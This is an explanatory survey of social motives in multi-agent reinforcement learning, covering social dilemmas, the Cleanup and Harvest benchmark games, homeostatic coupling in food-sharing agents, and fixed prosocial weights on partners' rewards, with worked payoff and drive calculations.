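# Homeostatic coupling and other built-in social motives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

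## Social dilemmas, intrinsic rewards and homeostatic drives

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, share an environment and learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive. When each agent learns only from its own reward, the group often does badly. The agents use up a resource they all depend on, or leave undone a job that everybody needs but that earns no reward. Researchers have tried to fix this by building social motives into the agents, mostly as extra rewards that depend on how other agents behave or fare. In homeostatic coupling, one of the newer proposals, each agent has a simulated bodily need, such as energy, and a partner's need counts as part of the agent's own. Researchers have studied several alternative motives for longer, often in two small computer games, Cleanup and Harvest.

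### One learner, then several

A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually as probabilities. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the sum of future rewards grows, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later, the agent maximises the expected value of

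r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A common setting is 0.99. At that value a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. This matters for shared resources, where the benefit of taking comes at once and the damage may come hundreds of steps later.

In a Markov game, several agents share an environment, and its next state and each agent's reward depend on everyone's actions. The simplest way to train such a group is to give each agent its own learning algorithm. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) took this approach, in which each learner treats the other agent as part of the environment. But that part of the environment keeps changing as the other agent learns. A patch of apples that was safe to leave for later stops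 being safe once a neighbour has learned to strip it, and the first agent observes only that its old policy now brings less reward. It also doesn't consider that its own restraint might teach the others restraint. These independent learners are the usual baseline for experiments on social motives.

### The dilemma as a table

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, at least in some circumstances, although all do better if all cooperate. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues give it these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

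| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

The four payoffs are conventionally written as R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), T for defecting against a cooperator (4) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). A game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S (so that taking turns at exploitation yields less than steady cooperation), and if players have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

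The exact payoffs matter little to the structure of the dilemma. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, use −1, −2, −3 and 0 for R, P, S and T, which preserves it. Learning algorithms are more sensitive to the values. In the paper's tests, one incentive scheme produced high cooperation on the original payoffs but not on rescaled ones.

### From single moves to long games

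In the table, cooperation is a single move, but keeping a fishery alive takes thousands of moves, none of which is cooperative by itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies as cooperative or defecting. To identify a sequential social dilemma, they choose a set of each, let the policies play each other, enter the long-run payoffs in a table, and check whether they satisfy the inequalities above.

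In Gathering, one of their games, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. Leibo and colleagues classed policies that seldom used the beam as cooperative and policies that used it often as defecting. They concede that cooperativeness is a matter of degree, so someone has to set the cut-offs, and a policy in the middle may belong to neither group.

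### Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) set the usual form of the two games that now serve as standard tests. Both games place five agents on a grid, and each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, and apples are the only source of positive reward.

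Cleanup is what economists would call a public goods problem. Five agents earn reward by picking apples in a field watered by a river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Every episode starts with more waste than that, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river is too far from the field to pick apples. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if all five do this, none of them earns anything.

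Harvest has no river. Apples grow back where other apples are still standing, and the rate depends on how many there are within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. In Harvest, an agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains one point, but no more apples grow there for anyone until the game resets. Agents only need to hold back in this game, whereas Cleanup requires them to contribute actively.

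Agents in both games can also punish each other with a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. Each hit therefore lowers the group's total by 51 points, the value of 51 apples, so a group that punishes often can score poorly even when apples are plentiful. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses these penalties. Other details, such as map size, field of view and regrowth rates, vary between implementations, so scores from different versions are hard to compare.

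Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used an earlier version of Harvest in which the beam took its target out of the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but a group at first did not. For roughly 900 episodes the agents got better at finding apples, until they were so good at it that they stripped the map halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half of what they had collected at the start of training, when they were moving at random. The group later recovered because agents learned to shoot each other out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any one time and gave the apples a chance to regrow. With the beam switched off, the final policies were much less sustainable.

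### Reading a Schelling diagram

Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, to check whether games this complicated are social dilemmas. A payoff table for five agents and two kinds of policy would need 32 cells. The diagram instead plots one agent's payoff against the number of *other* agents that cooperate, with one curve for when that agent cooperates and another for when it defects.

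The Prisoner's Dilemma has a very small Schelling diagram. If the other player defects, the payoff is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the other player cooperates, the payoffs are 3 and 4. The defection curve is above the cooperation curve everywhere, so each player is tempted to defect. But the right end of the cooperation curve (3) is higher than the left end of the defection curve (1), so both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The conditions for a social dilemma are similar in larger groups. Universal cooperation must give each player a higher payoff than universal defection, and a higher payoff than cooperating alone among defectors. The defection curve must also be above the cooperation curve on the left, where few others cooperate (fear), on the right, where many do (greed), or at both ends.

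Measuring the curves requires agents that cooperate and agents that defect, and nobody can write good policies for these games by hand. Hughes and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of agent under altered rules. In Cleanup, they made some agents free riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast reimplementation of these and other games, instead trained cooperators on the group's common reward and defectors on individual reward.

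Both teams found a dilemma in both games. In the version by Guo and colleagues, the motive to defect is greed in Cleanup and fear in Harvest. Apples grow in Cleanup only when at least three agents clean, and once enough do, an agent that stays in the field does better. On the open map in Harvest, a single defector can ruin the others by eating the last apple of each patch while they hold back, but an agent surrounded by cooperators does better to cooperate too. A diagram like this is evidence only about the policies used to make it, so it is reassuring that two quite different ways of producing those policies both led to a dilemma.

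Independent learners fail these tests badly. In Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup, agents trained on their own rewards ended with a return of zero. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier language models in extended versions of both games. The models showed promise, but none fully resolved either dilemma. One agent stated outright that it could rely on the others' cleaning and concentrate on harvesting.

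### Why not simply reward the group?

The extrinsic reward is the reward that the environment gives, such as one point per apple. An intrinsic reward is one that the designer builds into the agent to supplement or replace the extrinsic reward. The idea comes from work on single agents. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) note in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that intrinsic reward in that work has often meant a reward for curiosity. In a social dilemma, the intrinsic reward depends on the other agents. It changes what an agent learns from, but researchers still judge the group by its collective return, which is the total extrinsic reward of all agents.

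An obvious alternative is to give every agent the group's total reward. Then no agent gains by defecting, which in theory removes the dilemma.

One difficulty is that an agent then collects reward for things it did not do. If an agent stands idle by the river in Cleanup while four others eat, its reward goes up and its learning algorithm credits standing idle. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call such signals spurious rewards and point out that they get worse as the group grows. The paper also describes a "lazy agent" problem, with an example from football. Two players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

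How much the credit problem lowers returns under shared reward depends on the game. Guo and colleagues trained agents at several levels of sharing. The problem appeared in Cleanup, where fully common reward brought a return of 970, but counting another agent's apple half as much as one's own brought 1,780. It was hard to detect on the open Harvest map, where fully common reward did best, with a return of 420 against 67 for individual reward.

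The other difficulty is that, outside a simulation, an agent may be unable to see what others earn. Hughes and colleagues mention privacy, and Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give the example of autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. This is a good argument against a group reward, but it also applies to many intrinsic rewards, since an agent can't compare its reward with another's without knowing both. It applies to homeostatic coupling too, which requires access to a partner's internal state. That state is no more public than a reward unless it has outward signs.

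Hughes and colleagues have another reason not to pool rewards. They study how cooperation can arise among separate individuals, as it does among people, and a pooled reward would build that cooperation in from the start.

### Rewards from a body

In all of the above, an apple is worth 1 whether the agent has eaten none or fifty. Homeostatic reinforcement learning drops that assumption. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed it as a theory of animal behaviour. The agent has an internal state, such as its energy or temperature, and a set point, the value at which that state should stay. The drive D measures how far the state is from the set point. Reward is whatever reduction in drive an action brings about. In the notation of Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*,

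r = β(D before − D after)

where β is a constant that sets the scale.

In one of Yoshida and Man's environments, the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, β is 100, each step uses 0.003 of energy and a meal restores 0.1. If an agent at −0.5 eats, its energy rises to −0.403, its drive falls from 0.25 to about 0.162, and its reward is 100 × (0.25 − 0.162), or about 8.8. The same meal would earn about 1.0 at −0.1, and about −0.9 at the set point, because the agent overshoots. Hungrier agents get more reward from food because the drive squares the distance from the set point, so this effect doesn't need a separate rule.

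It may seem odd to reward the *change* in drive when the aim is to keep drive low. Keramati and Gutkin proved that the two come to the same thing as long as the agent discounts the future. In discrete steps the algebra is short. The discounted sum of the differences D₀ − D₁, D₁ − D₂ and so on (leaving out β) rearranges to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so an agent can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. If γ were 1, the differences would cancel and leave only the first drive minus the last. An agent could then starve for most of its life and eat at the end without losing any reward.

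In these terms, the homeostatic reward is an intrinsic reward that fully replaces the environment's reward. As defined so far, it is also entirely selfish, since D depends only on the agent's own state. Yoshida and Man's coupling adds the partner's drive, multiplied by a weight, to D. What does coupling achieve that a share of the partner's reward would not? Where do the experiments on coupling and on older alternatives agree, given that they mostly use different games? Which of these motives still works when the partner takes and never gives anything back?

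## Homeostatic coupling in food-sharing agents

The experiments on homeostatic coupling are based on a study of monkeys. *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys* (de Waal, 2000) describes tests in which two capuchins sat on either side of a mesh and only one had food, some of which regularly ended up with the other. Yoshida and Man simplified this situation for reinforcement learning agents and looked for the smallest change that would make a self-interested agent share. They reported their first results in a workshop paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). The full paper (2025) uses the same three tasks and adds agents that learn to infer a partner's hunger from outward signs.

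### The coupled drive and the four conditions

Yoshida and Man replace the agent's own drive with a coupled one:

D = D_own + w · D_partner

The coupling weight w is 0.5 in all their experiments, so a partner's hunger counts half as much as the agent's own. The reward is still the fall in D, which means that a coupled agent can now earn reward in two ways, by eating or by making its partner less hungry. (Since the reward is a difference between drives, this is algebraically the same as adding half of the partner's homeostatic reward to the agent's own.)

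An agent could also simply observe how hungry its partner is, without any effect on its own drive. Yoshida and Man call this cognitive empathy and call the coupling affective empathy. The labels come from psychology, but here they mean only an extra input to the agent's network and an extra term in its drive. Combining the two gives four conditions:

| Condition | Observes the partner's state | Drive includes the partner's drive |
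|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Cognitive | yes | no |
| Affective | no | yes |
| Full | yes | yes |

In every condition, the agents learn with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and use networks with memory of earlier steps. This memory matters in the affective condition, where an agent is affected by its partner's hunger but cannot see it.

### One decision about food

The simplest task has two agents, the Possessor, which has food, and the Partner, which has none and cannot act. At each step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. Each agent's energy is either High or Low, and getting food sets it to High. If an agent gets no food on a given step, it drops from High to Low with probability 0.1, or stays at Low if it is already there. The episode ends if either agent spends ten steps in a row at Low.

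The drive in this task is the negative logarithm of a state's "desirability", which Yoshida and Man set at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is about 0.05 at High and 3.00 at Low. The form comes from Keramati and Gutkin, who pointed out that drive can be read as surprise, because an organism's drive is higher in states where a healthy organism is less likely to be found.

A Possessor with no coupling should always eat, because eating guarantees it High energy on the next step, whereas passing exposes it to the 10% risk of going hungry. Yoshida and Man make this argument from a diagram of the task's transitions, but they do not calculate how large w must be for passing to be the better choice. Their numbers are enough to calculate this for a single step. Suppose the Possessor is at High and the Partner at Low.

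- If the Possessor eats, it stays at High and the Partner stays at Low. The coupled drive is then 0.05 + 3.00w.
- If it passes, the Partner goes to High, and the Possessor's own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35. The expected coupled drive is 0.35 + 0.05w.

Passing gives the lower drive, and so the higher reward, once w exceeds 0.1. At w = 0.5, the drive is 0.37 for passing and 1.55 for eating. The desirabilities don't affect the threshold, because moving either agent from Low to High lowers its drive by the same 2.94, which cancels out. The threshold depends only on the 10% chance that an unfed agent goes hungry.

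The same calculation for the other three situations gives a complete one-step rule:

| Possessor | Partner | Passing is better if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.1 |
| High | High | 1 |
| Low | Low | 1 |
| Low | High | 10 |

At w = 0.5, a hungry Possessor eats first regardless of the Partner's state, and a fed Possessor passes the food only if the Partner is hungry. Any weight between 0.1 and 1 would produce the same choices.

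The Possessor can follow this rule only if it sees the Partner's state, which it can do in the full condition but not in the affective one. Without that information, it has to rely on the time since it last passed food. Right after a pass, the Partner is at High. The chance that it is at Low is 10% after one step without food and 19% after two. At w = 0.5, the one-step comparison favours passing once that chance is above about 11%, so the best routine for a Possessor that cannot see the Partner's state is to pass, eat twice and pass again, which feeds the Partner every third step. A Possessor that can see the state would pass only about once in eleven steps, because a fed Partner takes ten steps on average to become hungry.

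### Sharing in the simplest task

The agents behaved much as calculated, although they learned with a discount factor of 0.99 and so took far more than one step into account. Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents in each condition and measured how long both members of a pair stayed alive, up to 2,000 steps. Episodes became long in the affective and full conditions but stayed short in the none and cognitive conditions, where the Possessor rarely passed food.

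The two coupled conditions also differed, as the one-step rule would suggest. Affective agents passed food very often and kept the Partner supplied with more than it needed. Full agents passed more often when the Partner was at Low. Yoshida and Man measure this by counting passes made to a hungry Partner. The count was no higher for affective agents than for selfish ones, because the affective agents' Partner was hardly ever hungry and there were few occasions to count.

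Long survival in this task does not by itself show that agents have learned to help, because random sharing can also keep both alive. If the Possessor tossed a coin at each step to decide who eats, an agent would fail only after going hungry and then losing about nine tosses in a row. Under the published rules, that takes several thousand steps on average, which is longer than the 2,000-step limit. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it starts out sharing. The experiment shows that self-interested agents unlearn passing, coupled agents keep it, and full agents learn to time it. Evidence that coupling can make agents learn a helpful routine from scratch has to come from the harder tasks.

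The failure of the cognitive condition is not surprising either, because giving an agent another input does not change what it is rewarded for. If eating is always best for the Possessor, it is still best when the Possessor can see that the Partner is starving. One possible exception is an agent that earns a steady reward, such as one point per apple. The episode ends if the Partner fails, so this agent would lose its future reward and would have a selfish reason to keep the Partner alive.

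Homeostatic reward happens to close most of this loophole. A Possessor that eats at every step stays at High, so its drive never changes and its reward is zero from then on. It therefore loses nothing when the episode ends. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed the loophole altogether by letting the episode continue after the partner's death. Sanyal found the same difference between observing and coupling in a small hand-built controller, but cautioned that observation might still support helping in richer systems. Similarly, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, found that agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma did not cooperate when they predicted their opponent but gave its payoffs no weight.

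### Carrying food across a grid

In the second task, the two agents are on a line of five positions, with the Partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right end. To feed the Partner, the Possessor must pick up food, carry it four positions to the left and pass it over. It can eat the food at any point on the way.

Energy is now a continuous number, as in the earlier example of a hungry agent's meal. Each step uses 0.003 and a meal restores 0.1. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

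Because the drive is squared, a coupled agent's choice depends on how hungry both agents are. Suppose the Possessor is next to the Partner and holding food, with its own energy at −0.1 and the Partner's at −0.5. With Yoshida and Man's scaling constant of 100, the Possessor gets a reward of about 0.8 for eating the food and about 4.3 for passing it. If the two energy levels were swapped, eating would give a much larger reward than passing. At w = 0.5, passing gives the larger reward when the Partner's shortfall is at least roughly twice the Possessor's.

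An agent acting at random is unlikely to complete a delivery here, since it takes a fairly long sequence of correct moves. A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. In the none and cognitive conditions, episodes again stayed short and the agents did not learn to help. In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor learned to fetch, carry and pass food. This is much better evidence that coupling can produce a helpful routine.

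The affective agents again timed their feeding poorly. The Partner's drive varied a lot in that condition, and records of its energy at mealtimes show that the Possessor fed it at many different levels. Bad timing does more harm than in the first task, because a meal can now push the Partner past its set point and *raise* its drive. Full agents could see the Partner's energy and avoid this.

The Possessor gives up little by helping in the grid, though. A delivery and the walk back take ten steps, and each agent needs a meal about every 33 steps, so feeding both takes the Possessor about 12 steps in every 33. Walking uses no more energy than standing still, and food does not run out. Because a selfish Possessor gains nothing from a delivery, the grid is a good test of whether an agent has any motive to help, but it doesn't show much about whether that motive would hold up if helping required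 a larger sacrifice. In Cleanup, by contrast, an agent gives up apples for as long as it cleans.

### Rescue in an open field

In the third task, two agents move around a continuous two-dimensional field. Both can collect, eat and pass food, so there is no distinction between Possessor and Partner. Each uses 0.001 of energy per step. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and depends on the other to bring it food, and the episode ends if either falls below −1.

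Accidents make this happen even to agents that look after themselves. While both can move, each has a 0.0005 chance per step of an injury that immediately drops its energy to −0.7, so the pair has about one accident per 1,000 steps. The injured agent's energy then reaches −1 in about 300 steps, so a pair whose members never help each other survives on average for at most about 1,300 steps.

This is also the only one of the three tasks in which hunger affects what an agent can do. In the first two, a starving Possessor can act as well as a fed one. Yoshida and Man consider this effect of hunger important, and they describe homeostatic agents as vulnerable, meaning that an agent in a bad state becomes less able to get out of it.

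Again, agents did not learn to help in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, while coupled pairs survived longer. In one sequence from the "affective" condition, one agent is lying immobile. The other fetches a food pellet and passes it over, and the first can then move again.

A meal in this task is worth 0.3 in the workshop paper and 0.1 in the full paper. One meal worth 0.3 gets any injured agent moving again, even one that is almost dead, whereas a late rescue can take three deliveries if meals are worth 0.1. Helping appeared in both papers, so it doesn't seem to depend on rescue being easy, unless one of the figures is a misprint.

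Selfish agents have almost no incentive to rescue each other in the field in return for future help, because the discount factor reduces the value of that help to almost nothing. An agent waits about 2,000 steps on average for its own next accident, and at a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away counts for about two billionths of its value. Selfish agents might behave quite differently with a longer horizon or more frequent accidents, but Yoshida and Man tried neither.

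### Reading a partner's expression

In all the experiments so far, the simulation gave agents the partner's true energy level, either as an input or as part of their drive. Animals can't observe this directly and have to go by faces, postures and sounds. The full paper therefore adds a version of the food-sharing and grid tasks in which the Possessor has to infer the partner's state from an outward expression alone.

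The expression is a list of five numbers that a small neural network, the encoder, computes from an agent's internal state. Yoshida and Man set the encoder's weights at random and never change them. They give both agents the same encoder because they assume that animals of one species express hunger in much the same way.

The Possessor has no access to the encoder's internals, but it observes its own energy level and the matching expression. It uses these pairs to train a second network, the self-decoder, to recover the energy level from the five numbers of the expression. Training minimises the squared error between the decoded and true levels, and continues while the agent learns how to behave. The Possessor then applies the same decoder to the Partner's expression. In the grid, the square of the decoded energy is the Partner's estimated drive, which enters the coupled drive with the usual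 weight of 0.5. In later work by Mohamed and colleagues, agents similarly learn a model of their own reward and apply it to what they see happen to others.

Yoshida and Man tested several variants in the grid. An agent that observes its partner could receive either the raw expression or the decoded energy level as input. They also ran every variant with a decoder that they left untrained, so that it turned expressions into arbitrary numbers. These are the average survival times of the pair in steps, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs:

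| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded state | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded state | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

The cognitive figures are all close to the 333 steps that a Partner survives without food, so those Possessors were not feeding it. Coupling through a trained decoder raised survival at least sixfold. An agent can evidently learn to respond to another agent's need without access to that agent's internal state, provided the two express their states in the same way.

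The finer comparisons are less certain. The best full condition lasted longer than the affective one, 2812 steps against 2147, but the intervals overlap. Giving full agents the decoded state instead of the raw expression made no clear difference. Training the decoder clearly helped in the full conditions, but in the affective condition the intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap so much that the benefit could be due to chance.

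In the right-hand column, coupled agents with an untrained decoder kept their Partner alive three to five times as long as the cognitive agents did, even though the decoder had not learned anything about hunger. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and do not explain it. They observed nothing similar in the food-sharing task, where energy has only two values, and suspect that the continuous energy level in the grid plays a role.

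An interval of ±802 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 1,700 steps, well above the average of 1,125. Since survival times can't be negative, a spread that wide means that some pairs lived very long while many died early. This may be because even an untrained decoder computes a fixed function of the Partner's energy. If its squared output grows as the Partner starves, the Possessor is rewarded for feeding it, even though the estimate is wrong. In runs where the output moves the other way, feeding brings no reward or reduces it. Coupling would then need only a signal that rises and falls with the Partner's need, which an accurate decoder would provide reliably. Yoshida and Man could check this by plotting each untrained decoder's output against the Partner's energy and comparing it with how long that pair survived.

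### Two agents, one weight

The experiments support only the fairly narrow conclusion that coupling at w = 0.5 is enough to make one agent look after one other when the helper gives up little. Yoshida and Man never vary the weight. This matters little in the food-sharing task for values between 0.1 and 1, which all lead to the same one-step choices. Above 1, however, the same calculation implies that a hungry Possessor would feed a hungry Partner before itself. Coupling that strong might endanger the helper, and therefore the pair, because the episode ends if either one fails. The experiments also don't show what happens in a larger group, where an agent coupled to four hungry partners at 0.5 each would have a drive made up mostly of other agents' needs.

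The self-decoder depends on both agents having the same encoder. If a partner expressed hunger differently, the Possessor would misread it and could not notice the error, because it trains the decoder only on itself. Expressions are also automatic in these experiments, so the Partner cannot exaggerate its hunger to get more food. An agent that could control its expressions would have an obvious reason to learn to do so.

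In the field, both agents learn, but they share one network and pool their experience. Yoshida and Man did this to make learning easier, following earlier work on multi-agent systems. Each agent's partner is therefore always a copy of itself, so a helper can never be paired with an exploiter. The shared network doesn't explain the helping, because agents in the none and cognitive conditions also shared one and did not help.

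The model differs most from the monkeys in the other two tasks, where the Partner does not act at all. De Waal gave one capuchin apple for 20 minutes and then gave the other carrot for 20 minutes. Active giving, which the model's pass action represents, made up only 0.3% of food transfers in the earlier experiments that de Waal cites. Usually the monkey without food reached through the mesh and took pieces that the owner was holding or had dropped, and the owner still ate most of the food.

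The capuchins' sharing also depended on how their partner had behaved. De Waal tested 16 pairs of females six times each. When the first monkey had let its partner take more food than it usually let that partner take, the partner let it take more in return. De Waal suggests that a tolerant attitude in one monkey brings out the same attitude in the other, without either keeping score. A Partner without actions can't reciprocate, and the Possessor's coupling weight stays at 0.5 whatever the Partner does. Yoshida and Man also didn't pair a coupled agent with a selfish learner, so their results don't show what such a partner would do with the food it received.

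## Fixed weights on other agents' rewards

Yoshida and Man's coupling adds half of the partner's homeostatic reward to the agent's own. Earlier researchers had tried the same kind of sum with ordinary rewards, such as points or apples. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent the utility

U = (1 − α) · own reward + α · partner's reward

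where the designer fixes α in advance. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at 1 it works only for its partner. Since only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy is best, the formula is equivalent to keeping one's own reward in full and adding α/(1 − α) of the partner's. An α of 1/3, for example, counts a partner's point half as much as one's own.

Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly use weights of 0.5 or less. At these weights, an agent gives up reward only if its partner gains more than the agent loses. At 0.75, it would give up two points to bring its partner one.

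### Tipping a pair towards the better equilibrium

In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging for mushrooms, which either can do alone. In one version, a player receives these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2 | −1 |
| **Forage** | 1 | 1 |

Both players hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both foraging, because neither player gains by switching alone. Both get more reward when they hunt together, but learning agents often end up foraging because hunting is a bad choice unless the partner is likely to hunt too.

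To analyse this, Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that each agent holds a belief p, the probability that its partner will hunt. The agent picks the action with the higher expected utility, then updates p based on what its partner did. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting beliefs that lead the pair to that equilibrium.

A selfish agent expects 2p − (1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts if p is above 2/3. For an agent with α = 0.5, hunting alone and foraging while the partner hunts are both worth 0, because in each case one agent loses 1 and the other gains 1. The agent therefore expects 2p from hunting and 1 − p from foraging, and hunts if p is above 1/3.

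Let h be the payoff for hunting together, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the partner hunts, and m for foraging together. The critical belief is then

p* = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c)

With h = 2 and c = m = 1, it takes these values:

| Payoff for hunting alone | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| −4 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

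Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem covers every game with h > c ≥ m > g. In all of them, p* falls as α rises, so the basin of the hunting equilibrium grows with either player's prosociality. Changing one agent can therefore be enough to make both hunt. Suppose hunting alone gives a reward of −1 and each agent starts with a belief of 0.6 that the other will hunt. Two selfish agents both forage, and each becomes more doubtful when it sees the other forage. If one of them has α = 0.5, it hunts. Its belief falls because its partner forages, while the partner's belief rises. The partner starts hunting once its belief passes 0.67, and the prosocial agent keeps hunting until its own drops below 0.33. If both beliefs move by equal steps, the partner starts hunting before the prosocial agent stops, and the pair settles on hunting. From a starting belief of 0.4, the prosocial agent would stop first.

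By the same theorem, once α reaches some threshold, the agent hunts regardless of what it believes its partner will do, and the partner learns to hunt too. In the game above, the threshold is α = 1, which means complete selflessness. A forager gets a reward of 1 whether or not the other player hunts, so hunting alone benefits nobody. Even an agent that weights both rewards equally should therefore forage if it is sure its partner will.

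Peysakhovich and Lerer tested these payoffs on pairs of reinforcement learning agents and varied the loss for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did poorly. Making one agent prosocial improved the outcome almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither arrangement guaranteed success. A designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's payoff, may therefore do best to give it a reward that includes its partner's. This depends on the partner being able to learn and on the game being a Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

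### Where one prosocial agent is not enough

With five players, the effect of one prosocial agent depends on who plays whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer had each agent choose one action per round and play it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four outer agents play only with the central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five would hunt. When everyone played everyone, one prosocial agent had little effect because it was only one of four partners for each of the others.

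Prosociality failed altogether in the weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive a multiple of the *lowest* effort in the group, minus their own effort. Coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents and a high multiple. This is probably because a weight on others' rewards gives an agent no reason to be the first to raise its effort above a level everyone shares. If everyone's effort is 2 and one agent raises its effort to 3, its own reward falls by 1 and the others' rewards stay the same, because the lowest effort is still 2.

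Peysakhovich and Lerer also built longer games for two agents:

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, plants are worth 1 point and a stag chases whichever agent is closer. Agents that step on the stag together get 5 points each, but an agent that does so alone loses points.
- In Harvest, which is not the apple game of the same name, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. A mature plant gives 2 points to both agents.
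- In Escalation, the agents get 1 point each for every marked square they step on together. If one breaks off, the *other* loses points in proportion to the length of the streak. A fourth game applies the same rule to rallies in the video game Pong.

Prosociality helped in all four, but least in the Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest version of Harvest. Making just one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this difference to what agents encounter while still acting at random. In Harvest, they often pick a mature plant by accident, and once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the agent being chased usually hits the stag alone and learns to avoid it. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt because they hardly ever reached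 it at the same time, and a weight on a partner's reward can't reinforce joint success until an agent has experienced it.

### How much weight a dilemma requires

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets more reward by defecting whatever it believes about its partner, so the weight α has to be large enough to reverse the agent's preference for defecting. With the payoffs given at the start, defecting raises the agent's own reward by 1 point and lowers its partner's by 3. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate when 3α is greater than 1 − α, that is, when α is above 1/4.

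*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of calculation into a measure of how hard a dilemma is. Each agent signs a contract to keep a share s of what it earns and divide the rest equally among the others, and gets no additional intrinsic reward. The game's self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is best whatever the others do. It is 3/4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 for the paper's versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt. With two players, keeping a share s is the same as setting α to 1 − s. Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula gives the same answer for this Stag Hunt, in which a lone hunter does benefit the forager.

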